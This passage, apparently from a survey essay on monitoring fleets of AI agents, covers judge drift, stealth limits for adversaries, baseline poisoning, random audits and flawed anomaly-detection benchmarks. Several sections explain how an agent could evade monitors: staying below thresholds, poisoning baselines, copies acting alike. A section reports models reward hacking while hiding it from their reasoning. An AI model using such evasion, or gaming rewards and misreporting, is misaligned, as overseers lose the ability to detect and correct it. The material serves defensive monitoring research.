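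The theory behind WATCH needed a correction as well. The first four versions of the paper left out the assumption that each observation may depend on the earlier values but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues say the correction doesn't affect their experiments. But the assumption could easily fail for an agent with a memory, which may behave differently if it reads a password file before a web page rather than after it.

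### When the judge drifts

If a judging model produces the scores, a change in the scores may come from the judge instead of the agent. Kaplan's comparisons can work with an imperfect judge because its biases mostly cancel, but only if the same judge scores the model before and after the change. A company that uses another developer's model as its judge may not know when the developer updates it.

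*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses anchors, a fixed set of examples that people have already scored, to distinguish changes in the judge from changes in the monitored system. The current judge rescores one anchor at regular intervals, and an e-process tracks the difference between the judge's scores and the human ones. Changes in the monitored system can't affect the anchors, so if this difference shifts, the judge must have changed. A second e-process monitors the system's own output.

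Li tested this on two datasets of chatbot answers and summaries, with 60 simulated streams for each condition. A common alternative is a rolling z-test, which repeatedly checks whether the judge's recent average differs significantly from its old one. At a 5% significance level, the z-test raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams without drift in one dataset and 67% in the other. The e-process did so on 3%. The z-test's rate is so high because the test is repeated with every observation, and each repeat can produce a false alarm. Running 27 independent tests at the 5% level would also give a 75% chance of at least one false alarm.

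Li also tried Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, with a threshold calibrated on streams without drift. It raised few false alarms. But when Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash, Page–Hinkley detected the change in only 8% of streams in one dataset and 40% in the other, while the e-process detected it in 97% and 83%.

The harder case is a judge that becomes stricter, because the monitored system then seems to get worse. Both e-processes may raise an alarm, and the first alarm does not always indicate the true cause. Li's rule attributes the change to the judge if the alarm on the anchors comes before the main monitor's alarm or within a set number of observations after it. When Li told the judge to score more strictly and set this limit to 300 observations, the rule correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 of 120 streams in one dataset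 and all 120 in the other.

The anchors have to provide evidence quickly enough. With 200 anchors and a check at every fifth observation, the rule never identified the system as the cause of a large artificial shift in the judge in the first dataset. With 50 anchors and a check at every twentieth observation, it wrongly identified the system as the cause in 48 of 60 streams. In half of the 120 streams with the stricter judge, the system had also become worse, but Li still counted identifying the judge as the cause as correct. A company should therefore test the system again after fixing the judge.

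For an agent monitor, the anchors could be old trajectories that reviewers have classified as harmful or harmless. The company should track the two groups separately, because if an update made the judge more lenient towards harmful trajectories and stricter towards harmless ones, the average score might not change. Similarly, Kaplan found in a preliminary test that an overall score did not show drift concentrated in two of seven kinds of behaviour.

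The same idea can separate a change in the agent from a change in its users. If the company gives the agent the same set of tasks every week and its behaviour on them changes, the users can't have caused the change. This works only if the agent treats the test tasks like real ones. Two judging models rated Kaplan's questions an average of 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test, although behaviour drifted no less on the questions that looked most like tests than on the others.

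## Agents that adapt to the detector

An adaptive adversary chooses its behaviour in response to the detector, whereas a model update or a new kind of work changes behaviour independently of it. With an adaptive adversary, changing the detector also changes what it has to detect. *Adversarial classification* (2018) gives the example of fraudsters who notice that very large transactions attract attention and switch to smaller ones. A bank that tests its detector on last year's fraud will then overestimate how much of this year's fraud it catches.

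In the early 2000s, researchers showed that informed attackers could evade intrusion detectors, including ones that modelled sequences of system calls. Later work has tried to establish how much an adversary can hide from any detector, and how much harm it can do while hiding.

### What an adversary knows and controls

Security researchers usually follow Kerckhoffs's principle, that a security tool must not depend on keeping its workings secret. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) therefore assume that the attacker knows the detection algorithm and its current baseline. They also assume that the attacker can add new data but can't alter what the detector has already recorded.

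Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, study an attacker that can replace the commands sent to a machine. The attacker knows how the machine responds and which commands the controller intended, and remembers everything it has observed, but can't predict random noise. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, go further and assume the attacker knows the exact alarm threshold.

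Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* called it unrealistic to assume that an adversary has perfect knowledge of the detector. An AI agent may well know how monitors work in general without knowing the threshold its own company uses. The assumption is still useful because any limit on a fully informed adversary also applies to a less informed one.

What the agent controls matters at least as much. The agent controls its own actions, and through them some of the data the baseline learns from. It should not control the log, the threshold or other agents' records. If it could edit the log, no statistical test on that log would be reliable.

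### Limits on any test

A monitor that raises alarms at random has a detection rate equal to its false-alarm rate, so a test is informative only to the extent that the first exceeds the second. For the best possible test, this gap equals the total variation distance *V* between the records that normal behaviour and misconduct produce. Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, combine this fact with Pinsker's inequality, which limits *V* in terms of the KL divergence:

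$$d - f \;\le\; V \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{nD}{2}}$$

Here *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate, *n* the number of independent observations and *D* the KL divergence per observation.

Suppose anomaly scores follow a normal distribution and misconduct raises their mean by δ standard deviations. Then *D* is δ²/2, and the gap between the detection rate and the false alarm rate is at most δ√*n*/2. To keep this bound at or below 0.1, an agent must keep δ at or below 0.2/√*n*, so the shifts of all *n* actions add up to at most 0.2√*n* standard deviations.

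| Actions | Largest shift per action | Largest total shift |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 20 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0002 | 200 |

Pinsker's inequality gives slightly conservative limits here. An exact calculation allows totals of about 25 and 251 for the two longer records. These limits apply even if the monitor is given the exact shift to look for, and real monitors have less information.

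The 10,000-agent company is in a worse position than the table suggests, because it can tolerate so few false alarms. If it tests each record of 10,000 actions at a false-alarm rate of nine in a million, a total shift of 20 raises the chance of an alarm only to about 22 in a million. The total shift would have to reach about 430 for the monitor to have a 50% chance of detecting the misconduct.

Bash and colleagues proved a similar limit for radio, known as the square-root law of covert communication. A sender transmits to a receiver while a warden tries to detect the transmission against background noise. In *n* uses of the channel, the sender can transmit a number of bits proportional to √*n* while the warden does little better than guessing. If the number of bits grows faster than √*n*, then for large *n* either the warden almost certainly detects the transmission or the receiver can't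 decode it reliably.

The law partly favours the defender. An adversary that takes 100 times as many actions can hide only ten times as much, so the amount it can hide per action shrinks towards zero. It can hide even less if it doesn't know how noisy the warden's observations are, in which case Bash and colleagues guarantee only an amount that grows more slowly than √*n*.

Bai and colleagues define stealth using the same divergence. They call an attack ε-stealthy if no detector can keep catching it while reducing the false-alarm rate faster than about $e^{-\varepsilon k}$ as the number of observations *k* grows. This requires the attack's long-run average KL divergence per observation to be at most ε. With ε = 0.005, a detector would need about 2,300 observations to reach a false-alarm rate of nine in a million, which agrees with the delay bound for a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation.

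*Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022) objects that this definition lets the total divergence keep growing, so a defender may eventually detect an attack that counts as stealthy. For example, with a constant shift of 0.002 standard deviations, the best test's detection rate exceeds its false alarm rate by only 8 percentage points after 10,000 actions, but by 68 points after a million. The paper proposes a stricter definition that limits the total divergence however long the attack runs. The choice of definition may matter little for an agent that works on short tasks and then shuts down. If an agent keeps misbehaving for months, the defender benefits from keeping long records.

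### When harm has to show

These limits concern how far the monitor's data depart from normal. They protect the defender only if doing harm requires such a departure.

In the system that Bai and colleagues study, it does. They measure damage as the extra squared error in the controller's predictions of its sensor readings, relative to the error that is normal without an attack. With one sensor, the extra damage from an ε-stealthy attack is at most *x* − 1, where *x* is the larger solution of

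$$x = 2\varepsilon + 1 + \ln x$$

For ε = 0.5 the limit is about 2.15, for ε = 0.005 it is 0.15, and for ε = 0 it is zero. An attacker whom no detector can distinguish from normal operation can therefore do no damage. Knowing more about the machine's internal state doesn't raise the limit. But this result assumes that the system is linear, and it depends on how damage is defined. Here damage is defined by readings from the same sensors the detector uses, so the attacker can't do damage without changing the detector's input.

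The same calculation applies to copying a large database. Suppose the monitor records how much data each action sends outside the company, and the normal standard deviation is 10 kilobytes. Under the limit of 0.1, an adversary could remove 200 kilobytes in 10,000 actions or 2 megabytes in a million. Removing a 2-gigabyte customer database would take a trillion actions, or about 270 years for the whole fleet. If the monitor used the stricter false-alarm rate and the adversary accepted an even chance of detection, it would take about seven months. Real upload sizes have longer tails than a normal distribution, so these figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that monitoring upload volume can protect a large database. It can't protect a password, because a password is only a few bytes long.

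The login bug described earlier, by contrast, produces the same call log as an honest fix, so the KL divergence between the two is zero no matter how much harm the bug does. To detect the back door, the company would have to record something it necessarily changes, such as how the program responds to a login without a password.

*Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) suggests another defence for cases in which evidence may come too late. As well as looking for signs of an attack, its method repeatedly checks whether a stealthy attack could endanger the plant, and issues warnings of increasing severity. In simulations of a chemical plant, the warnings came before an attack could cause damage. A company could similarly track what each agent could do if it misbehaved, and require approval before an agent holds both customer data and access to an outside address. The company wouldn't need evidence of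 misbehaviour, but the rule would also delay honest agents whose work needs both.

### Poisoning the baseline

When a company keeps updating its baseline, an adversary can influence the baseline as well as the behavior being compared with it. Security researchers call manipulating the baseline "poisoning". The earlier example of an agent that reads one more customer record each day showed that poisoning can work. Kloft and Laskov calculate how quickly it can shift a baseline.

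They analyse a simple detector whose baseline is the average of *n* past observations, each described by a list of numbers. The detector accepts a new observation if it lies within a distance *r* of that average, and then adds it to the baseline. They measure how far an attacker can move the baseline in multiples of *r*. If the detector remembers everything and the attacker supplies all *i* new observations, the shift is at most

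$$\ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right)$$

Each new observation counts for less as the record grows, so the attacker makes slower and slower progress. If the detector keeps only the equivalent of *n* observations, old data lose their influence and the shift is *i*/*n*. For a baseline of 10,000 trajectories, the difference soon becomes large:

| Shift of the baseline, in multiples of *r* | Poisoned trajectories needed, unlimited memory | Poisoned trajectories needed, fixed window |
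|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 17,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | about 191,000 | 30,000 |
| 5 | about 1.5 million | 50,000 |

Unlimited memory is safer but adapts slowly to legitimate change, which is the reason for updating the baseline. Kloft and Laskov also tried replacing the stored observation most similar to the new one, since this should preserve the variety of the old data. In simulations, the baseline still moved at a steady rate, and it moved faster than under the simple average when each observation consisted of many numbers.

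Limiting the attacker's share of the data works much better. If a share ν of new observations comes from the attacker and the rest are normal, the normal ones keep pulling the baseline back. The expected shift then levels off at

$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

An attacker who supplies 10% of the data can move the baseline by only 0.11*r* on average, however long the attack continues. To move it by a full *r*, the attacker has to supply half the data.

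The 10,000-agent company should therefore be careful about whose data go into each baseline. A single agent can hardly move a fleet-wide baseline because it supplies only one ten-thousandth of the data. If the agent has its own baseline, it supplies all of the data and can move the baseline much further. But individual baselines make it easier to notice when one agent departs from its usual work, so the company might use both kinds and raise an alarm when an agent's baseline moves away from the fleet's.

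The formula for a limited share assumes that the detector keeps accepting normal observations after the baseline has moved. In practice, normal work starts to fall outside the shifted baseline and causes false alarms. Kloft and Laskov show that a defender can use this against the attacker by suspending updates when the false-alarm rate gets too high. Their experiments with real web traffic and attacks supported the theoretical limits. A sudden rise in false alarms is therefore a reason for the company to inspect recent updates before accepting more. Otherwise, an automatic update might stop the alarms by learning from the poisoned data.

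*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) makes the baseline harder to poison. The original detector uses principal component analysis to find the few patterns that explain most of the variation in network traffic, and flags traffic that doesn't fit them. It looks for the patterns with the largest variance, which a few extreme observations can dominate. The robust version instead measures spread by the median absolute deviation, which is based on the typical distance from the median, and sets the alarm threshold from medians. Poisoning distorted the original detector substantially but had little effect on the robust one.

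Medians help because they depend on how observations rank, not on how extreme the largest ones are. If the data are normally distributed and an attacker replaces 10% of them, the median can move by at most 0.14 standard deviations, whatever values the attacker chooses. With 40%, it can move by almost a full standard deviation, and with more than half, the attacker can put it anywhere. Robust methods also give little weight to legitimate work that is rare. Work on the quarterly accounts, for example, might never become part of the baseline, so the company would get the same false alarms every quarter.

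The number of poisoned observations an attacker needs depends on the detector. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* estimates the expected minimum for several common detectors and checks the estimates on standard datasets. With such an estimate, a company could compare the amount of data an agent would have to corrupt with the amount the agent produces.

### Classifying with the adversary in mind

A defender who retrains a detector after each change in the adversary's behaviour is always responding to past behaviour. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) instead treated classification as a game between a classifier and an adversary, both of whom have costs. Changing a spam message costs the spammer something, such as lost sales, so the spammer changes it only if getting it delivered is worth more than that cost.

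The classifier can use this to predict what the spammer will do. When a message arrives, the classifier adds the probability that spam naturally looks like this to the probabilities of the other spam messages the spammer would have found worthwhile to turn into this one. It then compares the total with the probability that legitimate mail looks the same.

Suppose 1% of harmful trajectories and 0.5% of harmless ones follow an ordinary-looking pattern. A standard classifier would treat the pattern as weak evidence of harm, with a likelihood ratio of 2. If another 60% of harmful trajectories switched to the pattern once the classifier was in use, the ratio would rise to 61/0.5, or 122. The pattern would then deserve much closer attention than the standard classifier gives it.

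In experiments on spam, Dalvi and colleagues' classifier greatly outperformed a standard one. But the adversary they model adapts only to the standard classifier, not to the improved one. The method also needs an estimate of how much each change hinders the adversary. This is fairly easy to guess for a spammer, but nobody knows how much it would hinder an AI agent to do its work differently. If the estimate is wrong, the classifier may scrutinize honest agents more closely for no benefit.

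### Random audits as a game

Random audits keep an agent from knowing which of its trajectories will be read, and game theory can suggest how many audits to do. Analysts developed the relevant models, called inspection games, in the 1960s to plan arms-control inspections.

Suppose an audit costs $20 and undetected misconduct causes $1 million of harm. An audit always detects misconduct and prevents the harm. The adversary gains 1 unit from misconduct that isn't audited and loses 99 if an audit catches it.

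| | Agent behaves | Agent misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| Company audits | Company loses $20; agent gets 0 | Company loses $20; agent loses 99 |
| Company doesn't audit | Company loses nothing; agent gets 0 | Company loses $1 million; agent gains 1 |

In equilibrium, the company chooses at random whether to audit and the agent chooses at random whether to misbehave, each with a probability that leaves the other indifferent between its options. Fixed choices are not stable. If the company always audited, the agent would behave, so the company could save money by stopping, but then the agent would misbehave.

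If the company audits with probability *q*, misconduct brings the agent an average of (1 − *q*) − 99*q*, which is zero when *q* is 1%. In general, for a gain *g* and a loss *l*, the audit rate is

$$q = \frac{g}{g+l}$$

The company is indifferent between auditing a trajectory and skipping it when the expected loss from not auditing it equals the cost of an audit, which happens when one trajectory in 50,000 is harmful. In equilibrium, each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs, so cheaper audits would reduce misconduct without changing the audit rate.

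The company loses much less if it commits to an audit rate in advance. In the equilibrium above, it loses an average of $20 per trajectory, or $2 million a day. If it announces an audit rate slightly above 1% and keeps to it, the agent does best by always behaving, and the company pays only about $20,000 a day for audits. The commitment has to be credible, because once misconduct stops, the company will be tempted to save money by skipping audits.

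Auditing 1% of trajectories would mean 1,000 audits a day, far more than the company's two reviewers can manage. If they spent all their time on random audits, they could read 0.06% of trajectories. This would deter misconduct only if the adversary's loss from discovery were at least 1,700 times its gain. Audits are more effective against repeated misconduct. An agent has an even chance that an auditor will read at least one of its bad trajectories if it misbehaves in 69 of them at a 1% audit rate, or in about 1,150 at 0.06%.

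The game is a better model of a person who directs an agent to steal data than of the agent itself, because a person can lose a job or go to prison. An agent might care about keeping its access or avoiding retraining, but if it doesn't care about any consequence of being caught, the formula gives an audit rate of 100%. Random audits would then help only by finding misconduct, not by deterring it.

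### Measuring damage instead of detection

Detection rates become misleading when the adversary adapts. Urbina and colleagues attacked the acidity controls of a room-sized experimental water-treatment plant in several simple ways, and a detector with memory caught every attack. When they instead assumed an attacker who always stays below the alarm threshold, the detection rate was zero by definition, for every detector and threshold.

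"Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems" (Urbina et al., 2016) proposes measuring the most damage an attacker can do per unit of time without raising an alarm, and plotting it against the average time between false alarms. A better detector allows less damage for the same frequency of false alarms. Reporting the time between false alarms also avoids the base-rate fallacy, since "one false alarm an hour" is harder to misread than "a false-alarm rate of 0.1%".

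On this measure, the choice of model mattered a great deal. Water with a pH below 5 would damage the plant's filters. An undetected attacker would need more than five minutes to bring the pH that low if the detector used the most detailed model of the plant, but less than three minutes if it used either of two simpler models. The attacker could eventually succeed with any of the three. The simplest kind of model had looked good enough when Urbina and colleagues judged it by its detection rate.

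They also compared tests with and without memory on a water tank. A test without memory never raises an alarm for a deviation that stays below its threshold, however long it lasts. CUSUM subtracts a fixed allowance from the deviation at each step and accumulates the rest, so it eventually raises an alarm if the average deviation stays above the allowance. In attacks averaging 40 minutes, the tank overflowed under the memoryless test unless the threshold was so low that it caused many false alarms. CUSUM prevented any spill with one false alarm about every 170 minutes. That interval is based on about three false alarms in eight hours of normal operation, so the true figure could be anywhere from about an hour to 13 hours.

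Most of the earlier studies that Urbina and colleagues surveyed used tests without memory. Such tests, like the Shewhart chart, are best for detecting a single irreversible act but poor at detecting harm that accumulates.

The company could apply this measure to the agent that normally reads about 100 customer records a day, with a standard deviation of 10. The table assumes that the agent controls its daily count exactly and that its legitimate work doesn't change. The CUSUM has an allowance of five records a day.

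| Monitor | Average time between false alarms, per agent | Most extra records in 100 days without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline updated daily, alarm at 30 above it | 400 days | about 40,000 |
| Frozen baseline, alarm at 30 above it | 740 days | 3,000 |
| Frozen baseline, CUSUM | 740 days | about 550 |

All three monitors would catch an agent that suddenly read 1,000 records, so a test on sudden thefts would not distinguish them. The frozen baselines look better here partly because the example leaves out legitimate drift. The company should therefore measure the time between false alarms on real work over several months. Damage is harder to measure because someone has to define it and then search for the worst case. If the search overlooks a kind of harm, the damage figure will be too low.

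### How well AI agents fit these models

Bai and colleagues assume an attacker with perfect memory, but many agents start each task with no memory of earlier ones, so they can't learn across tasks which actions raise alarms. An agent can still learn within a session if it can see when the monitor blocks an action. Claude Code's cap on blocked actions limits how much an agent can learn this way. An alert sent only to a reviewer gives the agent no feedback, but it doesn't stop the action.

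To stay close to normal behaviour, an agent also needs information about what is normal. A language model was trained on a lot of ordinary code, but it probably has no information about the distribution of anomaly scores in its own company's fleet. It would have to guess, and a wrong guess makes it easier to detect. This advantage for the monitor shrinks if agents can read its documentation or one another's logs.

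The attack models usually assume one attacker among many honest users. A company's agents are often identical copies of one AI model, so a fault in that model could affect all of them at once, and they could act alike without communicating. If all 10,000 agents supplied misleading data to a shared baseline, the attacker's share ν would be close to one, and the protection that comes from a limited share would disappear.

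Copies also give the defender more evidence. If the company tested each agent's 1,000 daily actions separately under the limit of 0.1, the fleet could hide a total shift of about 63,000 standard deviations a day. A single test on the pooled scores of all the agents would reduce this to about 630. Pooling works only if the copies misbehave in similar ways, since one agent's misconduct would be too small to detect in the pooled scores. But if a reviewer finds one copy misbehaving, the company has reason to suspect all the others, which isn't true of human employees.

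#### Training pressure

An agent can become better at avoiding alarms without intending to. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more common. If developers reduce the reward whenever a monitor flags something, the agent may learn to stop misbehaving, or to misbehave in ways the monitor doesn't flag. Both earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour one over the other.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how this happened by accident at Google. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related terms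 in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A developer who counted only hacking-related terms would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. The detection rate of a monitor that caught exactly the hacks the model mentioned would have fallen from 89% to 64%. If the number of hacks rose in proportion to the signs of hacking, the number the monitor missed would have roughly quadrupled.

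In a comparable run where Google hid the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's explanation that the penalty caused the decline, though comparing two small runs can't show how large the effect would usually be. The experiment also concerned written reasoning, and the effect on a monitor of actions could be weaker, because it may be easier for a model to leave something out of its reasoning than to do the same harm through different actions.

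*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a related result with openly available models. When training included a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as a model's outputs move away from those it gave before training, the model learned to hack while claiming in its written reasoning that it was solving the task. This happened without a monitor. The penalty favoured a low KL divergence from the original model's outputs, and Bai and colleagues similarly define stealth as a low KL divergence from normal behaviour.

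Unlike a deliberate adversary, a model whose habits come from training doesn't adapt to a new monitor until someone uses that monitor in training. Developers can therefore keep one monitor out of training and compare its alarms with those of the training monitor. If the training monitor's alarms fall by 61% and the other monitor's alarms show no similar drop, the model has probably learned to avoid the training monitor. The comparison works best when the two monitors read different outputs, such as the model's reasoning and its finished code.

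## Faults in the data used to test detectors

A company choosing a monitor has to rely on published detection and false-alarm rates, which depend on the test data as well as the monitor. In *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, Wu and Keogh (2020) examined four popular collections of time series: production traffic from Yahoo, a mixed collection from Numenta, spacecraft telemetry from NASA, and measurements from an internet company's servers. They concluded that most of the series were trivial to solve, contained too many anomalies, were wrongly labeled, or had anomalies placed near the end. Much of the field's apparent progress might therefore not be real.

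### One line of code

Wu and Keogh call a detection problem trivial if one line of MATLAB, a language for numerical computing, can solve it using only basic operations such as means and differences. For the Yahoo data, they used variations on a single rule, which flags time *t* when

$$|x_t - x_{t-1}| > m_t + c\,s_t + b$$

The left side is the jump from the previous value. On the right, $m_t$ and $s_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the jumps in a short window around *t*, and *c* and *b* are constants. Some versions leave out $m_t$ or count only upward jumps. A computer search looked for settings that solved each series.

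| Part of the Yahoo benchmark | Series | Solved with one line |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 67 | 44 (65.7%) |
| A2 | 100 | 97 (97%) |
| A3 | 100 | 98 (98%) |
| A4 | 100 | 77 (77%) |
| Total | 367 | 316 (86.1%) |

More than half of the series (193) needed only a fixed limit on the size of the jump. Earlier papers had reported similar scores on these data using far more complex methods. One such method combined several neural networks, had about a dozen parameters, and reached an accuracy above 0.90 on part of the benchmark.

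The 86.1% is not a fair estimate of how the rule would perform in use, because the search used the labels to choose the settings for each series. But luck can't explain the result. A typical Yahoo series has about 1,500 points, so if a labelled point had nothing to do with jumps, it would have about a one in 1,500 chance of having the largest jump.

Wu and Keogh use an example from the server data to answer several objections. The one-line rules do have a parameter, but most detectors based on deep learning have ten or more. The measurement they showed was among the harder of that machine's 38, so they had not picked an easy one. Most of the 28 problems in that collection were as easy as this machine's, so the machine was not unusual either.

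They accept that a complicated method may still be useful even if one line of code solves the same problem. They compare this to a study that used deep learning to tell two mosquito species apart in photographs, with 97.8% accuracy. If someone matched that with one line of code, people would suspect that it relied on a trick, such as one species' pictures being JPEG files and the other's GIFs, rather than on recognising mosquitoes. The original method might still be good, but people would want to see it tested on new pictures.

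### Too many anomalies, wrong labels and late anomalies

In three of the NASA series, a single labelled anomaly covers more than half of the test data, and in about a dozen more it covers at least a third. Many detectors are sensitive to how common anomalies are, so results on such data may not hold where anomalies are rare. Anomalies that occur close together also make detectors hard to compare. Suppose a pump weakens over ten days and spoils one batch each night. A detector that catches only the first night's anomaly saves ten batches and one that catches only the last saves one, but each has found one anomaly out of ten.

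Wrong labels can make a good detector look bad. Numenta's record of taxi demand in New York has five labelled anomalies: the marathon, Thanksgiving, Christmas, New Year's Day and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven other events that deserved a label just as much, including Independence Day and the protests after a grand jury declined to indict police officers over the death of Eric Garner. A detector that found only these unlabelled events would score zero. The marathon label is also doubtful, because the anomaly was caused by the clocks changing that day.

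Many of the anomalies in Yahoo's data come near the end of their series. This is natural for systems that run until they fail, since there is nothing to record afterwards. But it gives a detector that always flags the last point an excellent chance of being right.

Together, these flaws make almost any score uninformative. A perfect score against wrong labels should raise suspicion of an error, and decades-old methods could probably reach 0.9. Wu and Keogh recommended abandoning all four collections.

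### The UCR archive

As a replacement, Wu and Keogh released the UCR (University of California, Riverside) Time Series Anomaly Archive. They had asked hundreds of research groups for data and received none. The archive has 250 series from fields such as medicine, industry and entomology. Each series begins with a normal stretch for training and has exactly one anomaly in the rest. A detector only has to output the anomaly's most likely location, so its score is the share of series it gets right.

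Wu and Keogh used two methods to make sure that each series had only one anomaly. One series records a patient's pulse. Its anomaly is subtle, but an electrocardiogram taken at the same time shows that it was the only abnormal heartbeat. Another series records the right foot of someone with an uneven walk, and Wu and Keogh replaced one step with a step from the weaker left foot. Nine out of ten volunteers could find the replaced step by careful inspection.

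In *The Elephant in the Room* (2024), Liu and Paparrizos objected that one anomaly per series is unrealistic too, since almost all earlier real-world datasets have more than one. They also argued that the archive labels only the most prominent anomaly in a series and ignores other suspicious stretches, which is another form of mislabelling.

A detector tested this way never has to decide whether anything is wrong, which is the larger problem for an agent monitor. Wu and Keogh acknowledge this and say that false alarms need a separate test. Nearly all of the 10,000-agent company's trajectories contain no harm, so a monitor that flagged the most suspicious action in every one would be useless.

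### How TSB-AD selected its data

Liu and Paparrizos built a larger benchmark, TSB-AD, by cleaning existing data. They started with 13 datasets that have one measurement at each time step and 20 that have several, and split some of those 20 into separate series. Four people then inspected the series and removed those with obvious flaws. The finished benchmark has 1,070 series from 40 datasets.

To check the remaining labels, they ran several detectors on each series. They accepted a label if at least one detector, at some threshold, could find the anomaly without misses or false alarms. If none could, they allowed up to two misses and two false alarms, and then corrected the label's boundaries or cut the series. If the anomaly still went undetected, they looked for the same pattern elsewhere in the series, and discarded the series if they found unlabelled copies. Otherwise, they inserted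 artificial anomalies to learn whether the original was hard to detect or the series lacked the context needed to recognise it.

| Dataset | Series collected | Series kept |
|---|---|---|
| UCR archive | 250 | 228 |
| Yahoo | 367 | 259 |
| WSD (web services) | 210 | 111 |
| Numenta | 58 | 28 |
| IOPS (web services) | 58 | 17 |
| NASA satellite | 54 | 27 |
| NASA Mars rover | 27 | 16 |

UCR, Yahoo and WSD supplied 69% of the single-measurement series, so Liu and Paparrizos used only 122 series from those three datasets to keep them from dominating the results.

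TSB-AD includes trivial anomalies on the grounds that sophisticated methods often fail even on these. Wu and Keogh's rule left only 51 Yahoo series unsolved, so at least 208 of the 259 Yahoo series in TSB-AD must be solvable with one line of code.

Checking labels with detectors favours anomalies that existing detectors can find. Suppose a collection has 100 real anomalies and current detectors can find 60. If the curators discard 30 of the other 40 because they can't confirm them, the apparent detection rate rises from 60% to 86%. This may do little damage when ranking detectors, but it would be serious in a test set for agent monitors, because a company most needs to know about misconduct that no existing monitor can detect.

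Cleaner data have changed researchers' conclusions. Park and Kang (2026) report in *PaAno* that large neural networks showed no significant advantage over simpler methods once researchers had corrected both the data and the scoring.

### Intrusion data and training on the future

Security researchers found similar faults much earlier. In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested intrusion detectors for DARPA, the US military's research agency, on simulated traffic from an Air Force base. Axelsson suspected that this evaluation was too easy. John McHugh objected in *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000) that nobody had shown that the simulated background traffic resembled real traffic, so the false-alarm rates meant little.

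Mahoney and Chan (2003) then found that a detector could identify many attacks from a single number. Every internet packet carries a "time to live", a counter that each router reduces by one. In the 1999 data, the values 126 and 253 appeared only in attacks, while most of the background traffic had 127 or 254. This difference was an accident of the simulation, like the imagined JPEGs and GIFs.

The 1998 data also became the KDD Cup 99 dataset, which researchers used for many years. In *A Detailed Analysis of the KDD CUP 99 Data Set*, Tavallaee and colleagues (2009) found that about 75% of the dataset's test records were duplicates and about 80% were attacks. They trained 21 simple classifiers, and all 21 correctly classified the same 86% of the test records, which left little room to show that a new method was better.

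*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common errors and found at least three in every paper. In 73% of the papers, there was at least some "data snooping", in which a detector learns from information it wouldn't have in real use. One form is training on data from after the test period. For example, a malware detector trained on samples from 2020 and tested on samples from 2018 has learned about malware that nobody had discovered in 2018.

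Developers of agent monitors can easily let future data into the baseline by shuffling a year of trajectories before dividing them into training and test sets. Suppose a company gives its agents a new password tool in June, and they use it 5,000 times by December. A baseline built from the shuffled data treats the first use as routine. A live monitor in June would have no record of the tool and would probably raise an alarm, so the test understates the false-alarm rate.

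Data preparation can also give a detector information from later in the series. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026) rescales each TSB-AD series using the mean and standard deviation of the whole series, including the part after the moment being scored. The paper states that it studies offline detection, where this is legitimate, but its scores don't measure how well the same detectors would work on a stream.

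### TrajBench

*TrajAD*, released in February 2026, introduced a detector and TrajBench, the 63,484 trajectories used to train and test it. The researchers started from expert demonstrations of mathematics, reasoning, programming, web navigation and tasks in simulated physical environments. A model checked the reasoning in these demonstrations and rejected about 8% of them. The researchers then picked a step in each trajectory, usually near the middle, and inserted an error. A language model wrote the rest of the trajectory as if the agent had carried on after the error.

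The errors are of three kinds, each about a third of the total:

- The agent fails because of faulty reasoning or a wrong tool call.
- The agent completes the task but takes a detour or goes round in a loop.
- The agent carries on although the task is impossible or already finished.

The researchers paired each anomalous trajectory with its original, so exactly half of the data is anomalous. They say this eliminates bias, but half is very far from the base rates a monitor would face.

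The detector is Qwen3-4B, a small language model, fine-tuned on 90% of the data. The baselines are four small language models that received instructions but no training on the task.

| Model | Precision | Detection rate | Found the right step and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 68% | 28% | 3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 69% | 65% | 9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79% | 69% | 6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76% | 70% | 6% |
| TrajAD | 83% | 82% | 54% |

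TrajAD did much better than the same model without training, so training clearly helped. But these figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 17%, or 17,000 false alarms a day in the 10,000-agent company.

The paper doesn't report how well a one-line rule would do, but one might do well. A detour makes a trajectory longer, and a loop repeats actions. To create some of the needless continuations, the researchers inserted a "Task Completed" message and told the model to ignore it, so a rule could look for actions after that message. If the two kinds of needless continuation are equally common, simple rules like these might catch up to half of the anomalies. It is also unknown how many harmless trajectories they would flag.

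A detector could also learn to recognise a change of writer instead of the error. In an anomalous trajectory, a language model wrote everything after the inserted error, while the normal trajectories are the original demonstrations. The researchers could test this by having the same model rewrite the second half of some normal trajectories without adding an error. If TrajAD flagged many of these, it would be responding to the style.

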